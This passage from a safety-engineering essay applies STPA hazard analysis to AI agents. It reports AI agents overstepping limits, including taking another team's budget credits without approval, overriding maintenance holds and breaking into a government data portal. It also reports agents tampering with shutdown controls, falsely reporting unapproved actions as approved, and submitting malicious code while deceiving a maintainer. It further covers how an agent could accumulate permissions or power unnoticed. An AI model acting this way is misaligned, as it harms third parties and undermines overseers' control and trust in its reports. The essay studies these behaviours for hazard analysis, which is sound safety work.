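where U means "until". Suppose that the context arises. The left half then requires the command immediately, but issuing it makes "c U a" true, which the right half forbids. A design can satisfy the formula only if the context never arises at all. Petzold and von Hanxleden replace it with a formula that requires the command at the first moment when the context holds. This version works, although it leaves no room for an acceptable delay, such as Thomas's X seconds after the train stops, unless the context includes the elapsed time.

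They also found that "not provided" has two meanings. It can mean that the command is missing at some moment while the context lasts, or that it is never given before the context ends. Under the first meaning, a controller that never makes this error also never acts too late or stops too soon, which supports the reduction of the four types to two cases. Under the second, lateness needs a separate check. Two teams using the same four types could therefore produce different requirements if they chose different meanings.

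### Language models as analysts

Several groups now use language models for some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a process in which a model proposes unsafe control actions from the results of the first two STPA steps, and an engineer reviews them and adds others. For the handbook's autobrake example, human reviewers judged 39 of 50 proposals correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The model did better with loss scenarios, 49 of 50 of which were judged correct and useful.

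Newer models would probably make fewer errors. But the superset claim is about whether the model missed any unsafe control actions, and these figures only measure how many of its proposals were good. The autobrake is also an easy test, because the handbook has been public since 2018 and the model may have seen the example in training.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six errors: an action can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Its example is a system in which data scientists modify language models that call other software. The paper reports that language models applied the checklist effectively, but gives no count of what they missed.

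Language models could help most by suggesting variables, a step that Thomas leaves to people. A model trained on thousands of accident reports might suggest the partly open door. Its suggestions would lengthen the list, but neither the model nor the engineer could show that the list was complete.

Automation also adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identifies include a report issued with unresolved validation errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Tampering is especially serious for context tables because if someone removes a variable from the description, the program will still generate a full table and an engineer will still find an answer in every row, so the omission may go unnoticed.

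### A controller with no list of beliefs

Thomas concludes from his tables that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables in the table, because a controller can avoid a hazardous context only if it can tell when it is in one. For the train doors, engineers can compare the variables in the table with those in the software. If the software has no variable for the doorway, they need to add one, along with a sensor.

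For a trained network, engineers have no second list of variables to compare. Even if a coding agent has a process model, as Richens and colleagues proved for sufficiently capable agents, engineers can't search its weights for a variable such as "no other copy of this file exists".

They can test for it by changing only that variable and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent deletes the file just as readily when no other copy exists, it is ignoring the variable. If it doesn't delete the file, it may be using the variable or reacting to something that accompanied it in the test, such as a folder named "backup". The test is worth doing, but it gives weaker assurance than comparing two written lists.

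An analyst can still fill in the table, because the contexts describe the true state of the world and not the agent's beliefs, but this makes it harder to turn the finished table into a controller that obeys it. Engineers can partly avoid the problem by enforcing the rule outside the network. For example, an ordinary program could check for other copies before it lets a delete command through. People can read that program's process model, but the program can enforce only rules about things it can detect.

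An open-ended environment is a more serious difficulty because it affects the table itself. The designers of a train door know its surroundings, and four variables can cover much of what matters. A coding agent with shell access can act on files, accounts, other programs and remote machines. Whether a command is hazardous might depend on who else uses a file, whether a scheduled job will read it tonight, what the agent did an hour ago, or whether a test server is connected to live customer data. Thirty yes-or-no variables would give more than a billion rows. Rules and abstraction could make that manageable, but no procedure can show that the table includes every variable that matters.

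Analysts can respond by using very abstract variables, as Carlucci and colleagues do for the people who oversee an AI model. The unsafe control actions they list include shutting the model down when it "is operating normally" and failing to replace its output with a trusted model's response when the output is harmful.

These contexts resemble Thomas's "emergency" and are reasonable at an early stage, but they are harder to refine. Engineers can break "emergency" down into fire, smoke and toxic gas, and buy a sensor for each. They have no agreed way to break down "operating normally" for an AI model. "Harmful output" is close to the two-row table that covers everything but doesn't help engineers, because deciding which row applies is most of the safety problem. An overseer who must replace harmful outputs has a correct rule but still needs a way to recognize them.

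## Do agents that pursue instrumental subgoals cause hazards that the four types miss?

Analysts fill in context tables one command at a time. This suits a train door, where a single command can crush a passenger, but an AI agent might become dangerous gradually. It could gain access, computing power and the trust of the people who review its work through steps that each follow the rules and harm nobody. An analyst who checked every step against the four types would find nothing unsafe, yet the agent would end up with more power than anyone meant to give it.

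The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed agents will tend to collect such things. As *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes his argument, rational agents converge on certain subgoals, including their own survival, because these raise the probability of achieving their goals later. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. It would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, because more hardware would let it calculate more digits, and to remove potential threats.

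In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five instrumental subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds optionality, taken from later work, which means reaching and holding positions from which many different goals remain achievable. Permissions and trust are useful to an agent largely because they keep more goals achievable.

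*The Veto Variable* reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found the argument weaker than its proponents claim. If an agent's basic desires are random, they make some choices more likely but guarantee none, though Gallow still found a bias towards "choices which afford more choices later on". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) traces the claim about power to an average over all theoretically possible reward functions, which is weak evidence about the one agent that a company has actually trained. These criticisms matter a lot for predicting how often agents will seek power, but less for STPA, in which an action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in the worst case.

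### Five harmless permissions

Suppose that a company lets its coding agent request five permissions, and a program grants every request automatically. The agent can ask to:

- read the customer database
- connect to outside servers
- edit the activity logs
- run jobs on a test machine
- comment on other people's code

Each permission is useful for ordinary work, and none does harm on its own. But an agent with database access, outside connections and log editing could copy the customer records to an outside server and erase the evidence. The analyst therefore lists holding these three permissions at the same time as a single hazard.

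In the table for the command "request log editing", no row looks hazardous if the columns describe only the current task, because editing logs doesn't leak data. An analyst who applied the worst-case rule strictly might mark every row hazardous, since the agent might already hold the other two permissions. But the resulting requirement would ban log editing altogether, and the same reasoning would ban database access and outside connections.

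With a column for each of the other four permissions, the table has 2⁴ = 16 rows. Four of them are hazardous.

| Database access | Outside connections | Test machine and comments | Rows | Requesting log editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Any combination | 4 | Hazardous |
| Held | Not held | Any combination | 4 | Not hazardous |
| Not held | Held | Any combination | 4 | Not hazardous |
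| Not held | Not held | Any combination | 4 | Not hazardous |

The unsafe control action is "the agent requests log editing while it holds database access and outside connections", which is of the type "provided". The tables for database access and outside connections each have four hazardous rows. One request completes the dangerous set whatever order the agent collects its permissions in, and the table for that request has a row for this case. The first table omitted the hazard only because it had no column for the permissions the agent already held.

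Leveson designed STPA for accidents that happen even though every part works. The permissions are a similar case, because each command is harmless on its own.

If there are n permissions and k of them are dangerous together, the table for one of the k has 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows, of which 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ are hazardous. A program can fill these in at once if the analyst knows which k permissions they are. Finding them is hard because thirty permissions contain 4,060 sets of three and 142,506 sets of five, and someone would have to imagine what an agent could do with each set.

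An agent can also gain influence without receiving new permissions. If its first hundred code changes were flawless, reviewers may approve the next one without reading it. An analyst can add a column for whether reviewers still read the changes, but only if the analyst thinks of that possibility.

Other gains are matters of degree. If an agent buys computing power in small amounts, no single purchase obviously gives it too much, so the analyst has to define the hazard by a threshold, such as the maximum number of machines the operators can monitor. The purchase that crosses the threshold is then a "provided" UCA, and every earlier purchase counts as safe, including the one just before it.

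### The point of no return

The answer to the permissions example holds more generally. The following argument does not appear in the handbook or Thomas's thesis, but it uses only one standard idea from control theory.

Let H be the set of hazardous states, and let V be the set of states from which the controller can keep the system out of H forever, whatever the environment does. Control theorists call V a controlled invariant set because, from any state in V, the controller has a choice that keeps the system in V. Jean-Pierre Aubin built viability theory around such sets.

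Suppose that the system starts in V and later reaches H. No state belongs to both, so there was a last moment t before the hazard at which the system was still in V:

s(t) ∈ V, but s(t + 1) ∉ V

At that moment, the controller could have chosen commands that kept the system in V. Because the system left V, the controller must have either issued a command that the safe choice excluded or withheld one that it included. Afterwards, no choice of commands could guarantee safety, so in the worst case the hazard follows. Issuing or withholding that command therefore meets the definition of a UCA, of type "provided" or "not provided" respectively.

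The argument doesn't depend on why the controller left V, so instrumental subgoals don't affect it. It needs a list of every command the agent can issue and a context that records the full state, including everything the agent has gathered so far. The system must also start in V. If a cut wire can cause the hazard whatever the controller does, the system was never in V, and the hazard may have no UCA, as in some of the autobrake examples.

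The unsafe step can come well before the hazard. Suppose a nightly job gives log-editing permission to every account that has both database access and outside connections, and the agent has no command for giving up a permission. After its second request, the agent can no longer prevent the hazard, although it holds only two of the three dangerous permissions that day.

The last safe step also depends on which controller the analyst examines. An agent that has to request each permission itself has a safe option until the last request, because it can always decline to make the next one. Its human overseer has no such guarantee, because the agent's choices are part of the overseer's environment, which STPA assumes will be the worst possible. If the overseer reviews permissions every Friday and the agent can collect all three in an afternoon, the overseer's last safe step may have been the decision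 to let a program grant requests automatically.

The same theft then involves two UCAs. The overseer fails to provide an order that restricts requests, and the agent later provides the third request. The overseer's UCA is more useful, because the company can write rules for its staff and its approval program but can't write a rule directly into the agent's network.

For a sufficiently capable agent, the overseer's V might contain no state in which the agent is running. The last safe step would then come before anyone switched it on, and the UCA would be "deploy the agent". In a related point, Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for a very advanced AI, trying to model one could still show designers that they should not build the system.

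The four types remain exhaustive, because a table with every relevant variable would contain the fatal row, but this argument doesn't identify the row. To find it, the analyst would have to calculate V, which requires a model of how every state responds to every command. Engineers can do this for small physical systems whose equations they know, but nobody has equations for how a team of reviewers responds to an agent's growing reputation. Investigators might be able to work out after an accident which approval was the last one that mattered, but beforehand that approval looks much like all the others.

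### When several controllers act at once

A controller can issue several commands at the same time, and the combination may be dangerous even if each command is safe alone. When the commands come from different controllers, each controller may have no information about what the others are doing.

Engineers have met this problem in teams of aircraft. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) studied drone swarms, crewed aircraft that fly with uncrewed ones, and similar systems. They call STPA powerful but conclude that it needs more guidance for controllers that work together. An ordinary UCA names one controller and one command, so an analyst examines each controller's commands separately, and the procedure doesn't prompt a check of how the commands combine.

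The proposed remedy is a new unit of analysis, the unsafe combination of control actions. Two controllers with two commands each can provide or withhold those commands in 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst then looks for contexts in which each combination would be hazardous. Eight more cases cover timing, such as one controller starting its command before the other has stopped a different one.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), an MIT doctoral thesis, developed this into a full method. The method looks for gaps in authority, where nobody acts; overlaps, where two controllers act; faulty transfers; and mismatches. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, it found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not. This is one case, reported by the method's developer, but it shows that the ordinary search can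 miss causes.

Combinations of commands don't make the four types incomplete, because an analyst can include the other controller's command in the context. But using a separate table for each command can lead an analyst to the wrong remedy. Suppose two drones are carrying a load between them towards a tree. If both climb, they clear it. If only one climbs, the load tips, and if neither climbs, the load hits the tree. In the table for the first drone's Climb command, climbing and not climbing are both hazardous in the row "tree ahead, other drone not climbing". Thomas's test for contexts with no safe choice would flag that row as a conflict in the design. The pair does have a safe choice, though, so the designers only need to make the drones climb together. An analyst would easily see this in a table of combinations but could easily miss it in two separate tables.

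The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose three agents can message each other, and each holds a different one of the three dangerous permissions. If the tables record only each agent's own permissions, they contain no hazardous row, yet together the agents can copy out the customer data and erase the evidence. Three agents with five possible requests each give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of requests. Kopeikin's method includes an algorithm that keeps the number manageable by starting with more abstract descriptions.

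An example from Kopeikin and colleagues shows how one controller's reasonable commands can together lead to another controller's unsafe action. An automated fleet controller proposes plans that a human operator must approve. It updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing and approves a plan only after it has stopped serving the mission. The UCA is the operator's late approval. The loss scenario includes the frequent updates as the cause of that UCA, although each update may have improved the plan.

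### Where the agent's goal belongs

The controller's reason for an action belongs in the loss scenarios, not in the unsafe control action (UCA). If one agent requests permission to edit logs to fix a bug and another requests it to hide a theft, the UCA is the same, provided both already hold the other two dangerous permissions.

Kopeikin and colleagues include intent in their description of a team's structure, which has seven dimensions. One is whether the team's members are cooperative or adversarial, or have mixed motives. An analyst using this scheme would note an adversarial agent while drawing the control structure, before listing any UCAs.

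Barrett and colleagues tried to work out in detail where an AI's goals fit. In their model, people are the controllers and the AI is part of the process they control. The AI's goals can therefore help explain either an unsafe command from the people or a good command that the process doesn't carry out properly.

One of their scenarios concerns an AI with its own goals that complies with commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. The relevant command in their general table is the kill switch, or the decision to keep the AI running. They classify the scenario as a command "not provided" or provided for the wrong duration. The cause is a flaw in the human controller's process model, the false assumption that the AI has the goals its designers intended.

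Barrett and colleagues then apply the scheme to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The agent develops a separate goal of learning more. While pursuing this goal, it picks up misinformation that leads it to treat one group as harmless, so it stops flagging that group's conversations and manipulates the samples its overseers check. They classify the scenario as a command "executed improperly", which is not one of the four types.

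Both classifications are defensible, because the overseers gave a correct instruction that the agent didn't follow and also failed to switch the agent off. But the same motive appears in one place as the cause of a UCA and in the other as the cause of a hazard without one. The same thing happens with an AI that obeys only because the commands suit its own goals. This counts as an unsafe decision to deploy the AI in the general table, and again as improper execution in the chat example.

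Much of this follows from drawing the AI as the controlled process. If the analyst instead draws the chat agent as a controller with the command "flag this conversation", its failure to flag a bomb plot is an ordinary unsafe control action of the "not provided" type. Barrett and colleagues exclude AI controllers and interactions between several AI agents from their study. An analyst who wants to list both the agent's own actions and the overseers' mistakes has to model the agent both as a controller of its tools and as a process that people control.

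### One motive in many cells

Sorting by command can hide a cause that several entries share. Suppose an agent wants to avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its work. It might edit a shutdown script, fail to report a fault that would get it switched off, and keep a hidden copy of its notes. These are three different commands, one of them withheld, and they appear in three different tables. An engineer who works through the tables in turn may write a separate safeguard for each and never notice that the same motive could lead the agent to defeat all three.

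A subgoal that leads to several unsafe actions matters most when engineers estimate how well safeguards work together. If each of three safeguards fails in one case out of a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases. If a single subgoal leads the agent to get round all three, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. A shared subgoal also gives engineers a reason to look for other unsafe actions that serve it, whereas a broken sensor tells them little about unrelated parts of the system.

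Barrett and colleagues provide a second version of their table that arranges the same entries starting from the AI's characteristics, such as agency or situational awareness, and ending with the hazard. They intend it for people who design mitigations, who can then try to prevent a cause or limit its effects. This version can group everything that follows from one cause without a new type of UCA, but the analyst has to have identified the cause correctly.

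### What experiments can classify

Recent experiments show that it is much easier to classify an agent's actions than to identify its motives. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits. The agent could scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without Finance's approval.

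Each task had eight versions, which differed in factors such as monitoring, the stakes and whether the rules allowed the shortcut. Each model ran each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The main kinds of instrumental behaviour all fit the four types of unsafe control action if the analyst models the agent as a controller. If the analyst instead models it as the controlled process, the same behaviours count as failures to carry out instructions or to report accurately.

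| What the agent did | Agent as controller | Agent as controlled process |
|---|---|---|
| Moved another team's credits without approval | Transfer provided while approval is missing | Budget rule not followed |
| Overrode a maintenance hold on a software release | Override provided during maintenance | Hold ordered but not carried out |
| Tampered with shutdown controls | Change provided while a shutdown is due | Shutdown ordered but not carried out |
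| Described an unapproved transfer as approved | False report provided | False feedback |

Some of these shortcuts may not be UCAs, however, because the rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The reported rates imply that models took the permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it was useless. If permission makes the action harmless, an analyst would mark those 18 cases as safe, although the agents did the same thing as in the other cases.

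The comparison between the two versions suggests that usefulness influenced the models. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. In the credits task, the blocked route left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team and wrote that Finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

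A blocked route is therefore the best available warning that an agent will misbehave, but it wouldn't normally have a column in the context table. The columns separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and taking another team's credits without approval is equally hazardous whether or not the official route works. The table needn't include what makes an agent likely to choose an action, so an analyst would have to record the blocked route in the loss scenarios.

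Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't infer a motive from the shortcuts. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and in 74 of the 83 shortcuts that a transcript review supported, the agent had tried the official route first. The tasks were short, with no long-running memory and no cooperation between agents. The results show that agents sometimes take a forbidden step when it is useful, but the study didn't test whether agents gather power through a long series of permitted steps.

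An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), looked at survival more directly by putting pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. Each agent could share its energy or take the other's by attacking. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The reported averages fit six trials per condition, with five attacks in the first and one in the second, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

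If the hazard is the death of the other agent, an attack is a "provided" unsafe control action, and failing to share energy that the other needs is a "not provided" one. With the default prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 ever shared energy, but only GPT-4o attacked. An analyst could not tell from the failure to share alone which model would also attack, but one who knew the models' motives could perhaps have predicted it.

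Such motives are hard to establish. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which agents resisted deactivation or tried to copy themselves, and attributes the behaviour to goal pursuit combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. In some cases, even goal pursuit may be the wrong explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a test in which models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. An analyst who had recorded the overwriting as a UCA would need to change only the scenario that explains it.

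Engineers can also reduce unsafe actions without determining the agent's motive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. They then tried three changes separately: a general reminder to report obstacles, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to record the obstacle and finish. Each change reduced the shortcuts to 4 in 18 runs. The approved way to finish gave the agent a safe command that it had lacked, but in one run Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded the obstacle only after it had overridden the maintenance hold and completed the release.

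## What happens when an agent does something that is not on the list of its actions?

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built a shortcut into every task, so they knew in advance which forbidden step each agent might take. An analyst studying an agent at work doesn't know this, and the agent may do something that the analysis doesn't include.

STPA analyzes commands that somebody chose to put in the design. Leveson and Thomas assume that engineers would never include a command that is always unsafe. This holds for the autobrake, because its Brake command has a legitimate use. The analyst can copy that command from the design documents.

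When an agent has a command line, a browser or the ability to write code, its designers choose the tool and the agent composes the actions. The 95 printable characters on a keyboard can form about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different lines of 20 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but some are commands that no engineer would have put in a design, such as one that erases every disk the agent can reach. The handbook's premise still holds for the tool, which has many legitimate uses, but not for everything the agent can do with it.

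Conventional systems can also surprise their users. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position instead. Apparently nobody knew that it could make this substitution. Because somebody had designed the feature, an analyst could have found it in the software's design and added it to the list, but a learned controller has no such design document to check.

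### No row in any table

In Thomas's four-tuple, the control action must come from the list that the analyst wrote for that controller. If the agent can issue a command that is not on this list, the analysis has no rows for that command and so contains no unsafe control action for it.

Type completeness still holds for all of A*, including the parts nobody has thought of, because the agent either issues a given command or doesn't. But a missing command reduces hazard coverage, and this is harder to notice than the loss from a missing variable. A table that lacks a column still has a row with a wrong answer, which a reviewer might question, whereas a missing command has no table to review.

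Failing to take an unlisted action can also be hazardous. An agent that sorts a factory's camera footage might process pictures of a fire and alert nobody. If "raise the alarm" isn't on its list, no analyst will ask what happens when the agent fails to do it.

An analyst who wants to keep the four types can list one action broad enough to cover everything, record the event outside the list of unsafe control actions, or update the list of actions whenever a new one turns up.

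### Listing one broad action

If the analyst lists "run a command" and treats the command's text as its parameter, the list covers everything the agent does through the command line. Erasing a disk is then a case of providing "run a command" with text that erases the disk, and type completeness applies to the written list again.

The trouble starts when the analyst fills in the table. Thomas's function HP is true when providing a command in a given context results in a hazard, but here the answer depends on the text. Write p for the text and D(p, Co) for "running p in context Co leads to a hazard". Under STPA's worst-case rule, one dangerous text is enough:

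HP("run a command", Co) is true if D(p, Co) is true for at least one p

If the agent has access to anything valuable, some text will be dangerous in every context, so every row of the context table is hazardous. Thomas's rules then require that the agent never run a command. By Leveson and Thomas's reasoning, designers should leave out the ability to run commands. This conclusion is coherent and may be right for some systems, but a company that wants a coding agent can't use it.

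The company therefore has to separate safe texts from dangerous ones. The simplest way is to add a column headed "the text is harmful", with the values yes and no. Such a variable makes any context table complete but teaches engineers nothing. The handbook's subcategories for parameters (wrong amount and wrong direction) don't help either, because a text has no amount or direction.

### One event at three levels of detail

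An analyst can also split the broad action into kinds. How well this works depends on the split, as an invented example shows.

A company's coding agent has to make a failing test pass before a software release. The hazard is that faulty code reaches customers. The agent can't find a fix, so it messages a junior colleague in the company chat, claiming that the test is broken and asking him to switch it off. He does, and the faulty code goes out.

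Each listed action prompts four questions, one for each type. The table below counts them for three descriptions of the same agent.

| How the analyst describes the agent | Actions | Questions | Questions about contacting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its tool: run a command | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| By what it affects: read data, change data, start or stop a program, change permissions, contact another machine, contact a person | 6 | 24 | 4 |
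| By the individual commands in its past logs | 40 | 160 | 0 |

If the list contains only "run a command", it covers the message, but none of the four questions would make an analyst think of it. If the list contains 40 individual commands, the analyst asks 40 times as many questions, and none of them covers the message because the agent had never sent one before. The list of six kinds works best because it leads the analyst to ask when it would be hazardous for the agent to contact a person. One answer is when that person can waive a safety check, which is what happened here. The "not provided" question is useful too, since the agent should have told the release manager that the test was still failing.

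So an analyst with a more detailed list of actions can find fewer unsafe ones. Analysts usually start with abstract descriptions and refine them. This loses nothing for a brake, because the detailed actions together cover everything in the abstract one. But when an analyst refines "run a command" by collecting examples, the list omits every command that isn't among them. The analyst can add a final row for all other commands, but that row has the same problem as the original broad action.

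Picking six good kinds of action is also easy after inventing the event. Another analyst might have treated the chat service as a machine and left people off the list. That list would prompt 20 questions, and the message would fall under "contact another machine", where an analyst would probably think of data leaks and viruses before a colleague who could be persuaded.

### Recording the event somewhere else

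An analyst could class the agent's message with the hazards that involve no unsafe control action. One way is to treat the agent as the controlled process and people as its controllers. The people then gave a sound order, "make the test pass", and the agent carried it out improperly. The analyst could also treat the agent's behaviour as an outside disturbance, like a gust of wind.

Both descriptions are accurate and could be used to classify the event in an accident report, but neither would help anyone identify it beforehand. Thomas's procedure for building scenarios starts from an unsafe control action already on the list, and "the agent does something other than what we asked" is as vague as "run a command".

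Treating the agent as a disturbance does have one practical advantage. Bridge engineers assume a maximum wind speed and build for it, rather than listing every gust. The equivalent limit for an agent is its reach, meaning the machines, accounts and people its commands can affect. Engineers can restrict that reach without predicting the agent's actions.

They do have to know what the reach is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which people got this wrong. Versions of the company's Claude model taking part in cybersecurity evaluations were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they were connected to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems.

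An analyst working from the intended design would not have drawn a line from the agent to the internet, so a list of actions based on that diagram would not have included an attack on an outside company. But the action wasn't entirely new, since this kind of evaluation tests whether a model can break into machines. An analyst could have listed "attack the target machine" and added a column to the context table for whether the network was really closed. The row with the value "open" would then have described the incidents. In these cases, the open action set is partly a problem of a missing variable, which context tables can handle if someone thinks to question the configuration.

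### Updating the list when a new action turns up

Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to refine an STPA as the design develops, so analysts can add an action after an agent has taken it. The new entry gives them questions to ask about every similar agent. In the chat example, the company would add "contact a person" to its list and could then ask which other checks a colleague might waive.

This depends on somebody noticing the new action. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three of the four incidents. In August it scanned a set of transcripts it had missed and found the fourth, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

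That search was thorough, and it suggests that developers can review agents' behaviour on a very large scale. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, so its first pass could check for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Actions that aren't on a list have no sign in common, so a reviewer searching for all of them would have to judge what counts as unusual.

Updating the list also gives up part of what STPA is supposed to offer. Leveson and Thomas present STPA as a way to identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. An analyst who lists an action only after the agent takes it is still discovering it in operation.

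### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, both of which were standard in its cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in those tests.

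In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

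AISI had granted internet access so that the agents could download tools. A list of actions based on that plan would probably have consisted of running commands in the simulated network, downloading tools and submitting the answer. Applying the four types to these three actions gives 12 questions. For downloading tools, an analyst might have asked what would happen if a tool contained a virus or arrived too late. The list would have covered only the intended use of the internet access and left out other things it allowed, such as publishing code or writing to people.

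Afterwards, the behaviour is easy to classify. AISI highlights four kinds.

| What the agents did | Type | What the analysis would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted malicious code to a real project | Provided | An action for publishing code |
| Tried to deceive people outside the test | Provided | An action for contacting people |
| Left harmful instructions for other AI systems to pick up | Provided | An action for writing text that other programs read |
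| Left messages and accounts that other agents could use | Provided | A link between separate runs |

All four are of the "provided" type, which covers almost anything harmful that an agent actively does, so the classification adds little. For the last row, a longer list of actions would not have been enough. AISI was assessing the agents independently, so a control structure would have had no line between runs, but later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. Kopeikin's method for teams of controllers wouldn't obviously have prompted anyone to look for this either, because nobody had set the agents up as a team.

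The four types look more useful when an analyst applies them to the people who ran the test. Their four commands were to allow internet access, switch off the filters, set limits in the instructions and stop a run. Applying each type to each command gives 16 questions, several of them good. One is "When would it be hazardous not to set limits?" AISI had given the agents no specific instruction against using the internet in this way or manipulating people. Another is "When would stopping a run come too late?" The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI then ended every run within an hour, but it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it happened. An analyst could have raised both points without predicting anything that Mythos 5 would do.

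The questions might not have changed the outcome. AISI reports that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved, so it had already considered the risk, at least in general terms. Under STPA's worst-case rule, an analyst can't dismiss a row as unlikely, so the risk would have been harder to accept. But applied strictly, the rule would have forbidden internet access in every run, and AISI couldn't have tested what the models could do under realistic conditions.

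AISI has since decided to limit the agents' reach. It is building finer network controls and real-time monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access each time they grant it. AISI (2026) states that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Engineers treat disturbances the same way, and this approach doesn't require a complete list of the agent's actions.

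The causes belong in the loss scenarios. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. This resembles the blocked routes in the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, but AISI adds that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

A false belief about the targets doesn't fully explain it either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. An analyst who recorded the cause only as a flaw in the process model, "the agent believes that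 the maintainer isn't real", would be accepting Mythos 5's own explanation too readily.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says it happened during the company's internal training and evaluation and acknowledges that its models were not authorized to do what they did.

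Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

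A list of actions for a research agent would probably have included searching the web, opening a page, retrieving data from a website, and writing a summary. Unlike sending malicious code to strangers in AISI's task, retrieving data was what this agent was supposed to do. An analyst can therefore describe the breach either as a new action, "break into a server", which has no row, or as a listed action in a bad context, where the agent retrieves data from a website without authorization to see it. The second description is an ordinary unsafe control action of the "provided" type.

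Under the second description, the four types would have helped somewhat. An analyst who asked when it would be hazardous to retrieve data would fairly quickly think of data that isn't public, and so arrive at the rule that the agent must not retrieve data it isn't authorized to see. That rule is right, but most developers would have wanted it anyway, and nothing in the row suggests that an agent looking up health spending might break into a government system to get its figures. The analyst would more likely have pictured the agent coming across a confidential file that someone had put online by mistake.

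No one could have written a separate list for this task either. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. At that scale, one list has to cover a huge variety of tasks, so its entries have to be about as general as "send a request to a website". The analyst is then close to listing one broad action again, with the request's address and content as its parameters.

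The case also shows how long it can take to add a new action to a list. For almost three months, nobody outside OpenAI could have added this one. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day, during a routine check of an inbox for tips from the public, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Other developers, whose agents might have been doing similar things, could learn of the breach only when it became public later that month.

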